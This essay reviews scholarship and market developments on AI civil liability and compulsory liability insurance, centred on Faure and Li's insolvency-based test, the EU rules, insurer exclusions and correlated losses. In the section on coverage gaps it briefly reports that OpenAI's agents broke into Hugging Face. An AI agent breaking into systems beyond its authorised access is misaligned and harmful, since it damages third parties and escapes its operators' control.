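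In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini argues that the EU should go much further. Like Li and Faure, Bertolini criticises the withdrawn directive as unnecessary harmonisation of tort law, but recommends a different EU law, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a single responsible operator, to prevent countries from adopting conflicting rules. Li and colleagues warned in 2022 that a uniform regime would not work for frontend operators, because their control over AI systems varies too much.

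If only the operator were liable, victims would not have to work out which of several companies caused the harm. But the other companies would have less reason to be careful, unless the operator could recover its costs from them. Large operators might secure that right by contract, but a small firm using a major developer's model would have little bargaining power.

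## Whether AI liability insurance should be compulsory

The European Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI liability also called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. Legal scholars wrote a great deal about the proposed liability rules but little about the duty to insure. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) reject the Parliament's version of that duty. They argue that the law should require financial security only where an AI application could cause more damage than the liable party can pay for, and should accept security other than insurance.

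### A robot in a restaurant

Faure and Li give the example of a robot that serves food in a restaurant. If the robot collapses, it may break the plates and ruin the carpet. The owner bears those losses and can buy property insurance against them. If the plates fall on a guest, ruin her dress and burn her skin, the owner may owe her damages, which liability insurance would pay.

The restaurant owner needs liability insurance only if the law makes the owner liable. The guest would probably have to claim from the developer if a design error in the software caused the accident, but could claim from the owner if the owner ignored the instructions. The owner can afford to replace a dress, but compensation for serious burns might exceed the value of the restaurant. The owner might therefore choose a policy that pays only for losses above, say, €100,000.

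An insurer calculates the basic premium by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 restaurants each have a robot with a 1% chance of injuring a guest each year, and that an injury costs €50,000 on average. Each restaurant pays €500, plus something for the insurer's costs and profit. No restaurant knows whether it will have an accident, but the insurer can expect about ten in total, and the €500,000 in basic premiums will roughly pay for them.

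### Why insurers may refuse

In 2022 insurers had little claims history from which to estimate losses from AI. They can add a surcharge for the uncertainty, but an owner who thinks their robot is safe may refuse to pay it. Nobody knew whether the law would hold developers or operators liable, or what victims would have to prove, which added to the uncertainty. Faure and Li also worried about proposals to compensate immaterial harm, such as discrimination by a system that selects online adverts, because insurers would find such harm much harder to predict than physical injuries such as burns.

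Insurers also need to tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 restaurants run a 0.5% risk and the other half a 1.5% risk. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone €500, although a careful restaurant's expected loss is only €250. The careful restaurants may then drop out, a problem called adverse selection, and the insurer would have to charge the rest €750. Insurers also face moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care. They can respond by attaching conditions to the policy or raising the premium after a claim, but finding out how a business runs its AI system may be very expensive.

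A survey provides some evidence of adverse selection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports the responses of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions for businesses, 100 in each of six countries. The Geneva Association, an association of insurance companies, commissioned the survey. Businesses that used generative AI often, or had severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance. But heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer that asks about past failures can charge for them. Adverse selection becomes a serious problem only if the insurer cannot find out which businesses are riskier.

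### Insolvency as the test

Faure and Li's main reason for making AI liability insurance compulsory is that the injurer may be unable to pay, which Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Nuclear operators are required to hold financial security for the same reason.

Suppose a firm worth €1 million uses an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm in a year. A precaution costing €20,000 would halve that chance, reducing expected harm from €100,000 to €50,000. The precaution would therefore benefit society by more than it costs. But the firm cannot lose more than the €1 million it owns, so its own expected loss would fall only from €10,000 to €5,000. It would not spend €20,000 to save €5,000.

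The firm is also unlikely to buy full insurance by choice, because the basic premium would be €100,000 and its own expected loss is only €10,000. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, taking it lowers the premium to €50,000. Spending €20,000 then saves the firm €50,000, as much as it saves society. If the insurer cannot see the precaution, the premium stays at €100,000 and the firm has no reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance would still compensate the victims in that case, and the high premium might lead the firm to use the system less.

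The survey results fit this theory. More than 70% of medium-sized and larger firms would pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would. Jia and colleagues suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and think they face less risk. Having fewer assets to protect could also be a reason, but the survey did not test this.

Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers check what their customers do, and the history of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that they will. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two American scholars, found in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. The Washington think tank CSIS describes their findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.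 *Insuring the ‘uninsurable’ cyberwarfare* (He, Faure and Chen, 2025) also notes that insurers distinguish between good and bad risks less often than theory predicts. Compensating victims is therefore a stronger argument for compulsory insurance than preventing accidents.

### High risk and insolvency risk

The Parliament wanted to make insurance compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li object that a system can be legally high-risk without creating a risk of bankruptcy. Under the proposed AI Act, for example, software for selecting job applicants counted as high-risk because it can harm people's dignity, but would not necessarily cause losses that its operator could not pay.

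That example is less clear than it looks, because one biased system can reject thousands of applicants. In the United States, the software company Workday faces a class action over algorithmic discrimination. The insolvency test has to include all the victims' potential claims, and for recruitment software the total could be large.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, suggest that American law might ease the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. Even a car that seldom crashes can cause injuries that its owner cannot pay for, so under Faure and Li's test the owner would still need insurance, though it should be cheaper.

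### Conditions for a duty to insure

Faure and Li would attach several conditions to any duty. One is that it should allow other forms of security, such as a company's own reserves, bank guarantees, bonds and agreements to share losses. If the law accepted only insurance, a technology that insurers refused to cover would become illegal to use, and insurers would in effect license AI systems. The nuclear conventions and the EU's directive on carbon storage already accept alternatives.

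Hospitals show how loss-sharing might work for AI. Many hospitals cover malpractice claims jointly instead of buying insurance, and Faure and Li suggest that they could do the same for claims arising from a diagnostic robot's fatal mistake. Hospitals know more about medical risks than an insurer does and, like the members of a shipowners' club, have a reason to monitor one another. Loss-sharing would be much harder for a loose group of small firms that use AI for unrelated purposes.

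Enough cover must also be available before the law requires it, or companies will have to give up useful technology. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, likewise argues that compulsory insurance works only in "mature and homogenous markets", which AI is not yet. The federation has an interest in keeping insurers free to choose their terms, but its argument is close to Faure and Li's.

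Faure and Li also think the duty to insure should fall on one party. The Parliament's resolution could have been read as requiring insurance from everyone who might be liable, so that several companies would buy cover for the same accident. Faure and Li prefer the car insurance model, where every car must have a policy. Someone injured by a self-driving car can claim directly from the car's insurer without working out whether the owner, the developer or the road manager was responsible. If the software was at fault, the insurer can try to recover the money from the developer.

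Compulsory insurance works well for cars because each insured vehicle is easy to identify. It is harder to apply to a language model that thousands of companies use for different tasks. A law could require cover for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, which would fit Faure and Li's preference for separate rules for each technology. They also suggest a guarantee fund for cases where AI has clearly caused harm but nobody can tell which system caused it.

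These conditions are hard to satisfy together. The case for compulsory insurance is strongest for AI systems that could cause enormous damage, but insurers are least willing to cover those systems. Faure and Li also want evidence of serious potential damage before the law imposes a duty to insure, and such evidence is scarce for new technologies. Schwarcz and Wolff's partial solution is for regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

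Compulsory insurance also has costs for the people it protects. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) criticises strict liability on these grounds. Consumers pay for companies' liability insurance through higher prices, and Geistfeld argues that much of this cover duplicates insurance they already have. To use invented numbers, if strict liability prevents €30 of harm per customer but adds €50 per customer to the cost of insurance, customers are worse off.

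Geistfeld objects to the liability rule, but a duty to insure could add to the same cost. The objection is weaker where a victim's health insurer can recover its spending from the company at fault, because that should make health insurance cheaper. It is also weaker against the narrow duty Faure and Li have in mind, which would apply mainly to severe losses that victims' own insurance may not fully cover.

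### How the new EU rules affect insurers

Faure and Li wrote before the EU had adopted the AI Act or its new product liability rules. In *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), Li and Faure examined whether these laws make AI easier to insure, and found that they do in some ways but make it harder in others.

According to Jia and colleagues' summary, Li and Faure expect insurers to benefit from clearer legal definitions, presumptions of defect and causation, and legal duties on AI companies. A definition of AI makes it easier to say what a policy covers. An insurer can check whether a company meets its legal duties before selling it a policy, which helps limit adverse selection, and can make cover conditional on meeting them, which helps limit moral hazard.

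However, Li and Faure also warn that the new rules can create legal uncertainty and worsen adverse selection and moral hazard. With presumptions of causation, for example, insurers don't have to guess whether a victim can explain how an opaque system works. But in 2022 Faure and Li had warned that if developers had to disprove causation, they might have to pay for accidents they did not cause, and the risk might then become uninsurable. The 2024 Product Liability Directive does not go that far, but insurers still have to predict how courts in 27 countries will apply its presumptions.

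Some of the help for insurers will also come late. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as CSIS reports. Until then, insurers cannot rely on those duties when they assess customers. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might eventually have led to compulsory insurance, because it provided for a review of the question five years after countries had put it into national law.

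### What insurers were selling in 2026

Businesses appear to want AI insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 90% of respondents saw a need for cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand among businesses in general is probably lower, because the survey included only businesses that already used generative AI and had recently bought or renewed insurance. Respondents also did not have to spend any money, and Jia and colleagues themselves call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high".

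Insurers have been more cautious. The Geneva Association names three main obstacles to insuring generative AI: very large possible losses, large average losses, and the difficulty of knowing how customers use the technology. In the United States, more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed wording that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was used. Not every insurer allowed to exclude AI will do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

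The wider market is more mixed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the pairings on which insurers had taken a public position, just over half were advertised as covered, a fifth were excluded, and the rest were unclear. The researchers relied largely on marketing material, so the share that insurers would pay for is probably lower. Several insurers offer cover for false statements by AI systems, and Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018. This pattern supports Faure and Li's view that insurance rules should differ between technologies.

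Many businesses may not know whether their insurance covers AI. More than 60% of medium-sized and larger firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Some may be right, because older policies often don't mention AI, but the outcome of a claim could depend on a dispute over the wording. AI agents make coverage harder to determine. CSIS reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security officers were advised to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an agent acting on its own.

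Specialist insurers offer limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be more than enough for the restaurant, or for the firm in the insolvency example that could cause €10 million of harm. A duty to insure might therefore work for small firms whose AI systems could cause moderately large losses, if insurers are willing to cover the way those firms use AI.

The large AI developers could not obey a law requiring full insurance, though they could meet part of a broader duty from their own assets. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, but a subsidiary gives victims extra protection only if it holds enough money separately from its parent or buys reinsurance.

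### Losses too large for insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. In the restaurant example, the insurer expected ten accidents a year and collected €500,000. If all 1,000 robots run on the same AI model and a faulty update makes each one injure a guest, the insurer owes €50 million. Higher premiums could build up reserves over time, but the accident might happen in the first year.

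Many businesses already depend on a few AI models, and Leung and colleagues see this as the only new problem for insurability. They found no product that covers the resulting losses across many policyholders. An insurer would not reduce the risk much by refusing to cover a single business, such as a restaurant, because the risk comes from the number of businesses that share a model.

Faure and his colleagues address a similar problem with cyberwar. Insurers usually exclude war because it could produce more claims than they can pay, but this leaves businesses without cover when they most need it. They propose several layers of cover, with the government taking part as it often does for terrorism and natural disasters. Insurers' losses would be limited, and the state could act as reinsurer of last resort, paying losses beyond what the private market can bear.

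CSIS proposes a layered federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses in the United States. If the government charged nothing for its cover, developers would receive the kind of hidden subsidy that Faure criticises in nuclear liability caps. The government could reduce the subsidy by charging for its cover, but it would then have to estimate the same uncertain risks that insurers find hard to price.

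Faure does not appear to have written about catastrophic AI risk. Others have proposed compulsory insurance for it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants governments to follow the model used for nuclear power. CSIS objects that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This objection applies much less to insuring the few companies that develop the most powerful models than to insuring every user.

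In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The proposal fits Faure and Li's wish to allow forms of security other than insurance, and investors might demand higher interest from a developer with poor safety practices. But investors would have no more claims history to rely on than insurers do, and a bond can pay out only as much as investors have put in.
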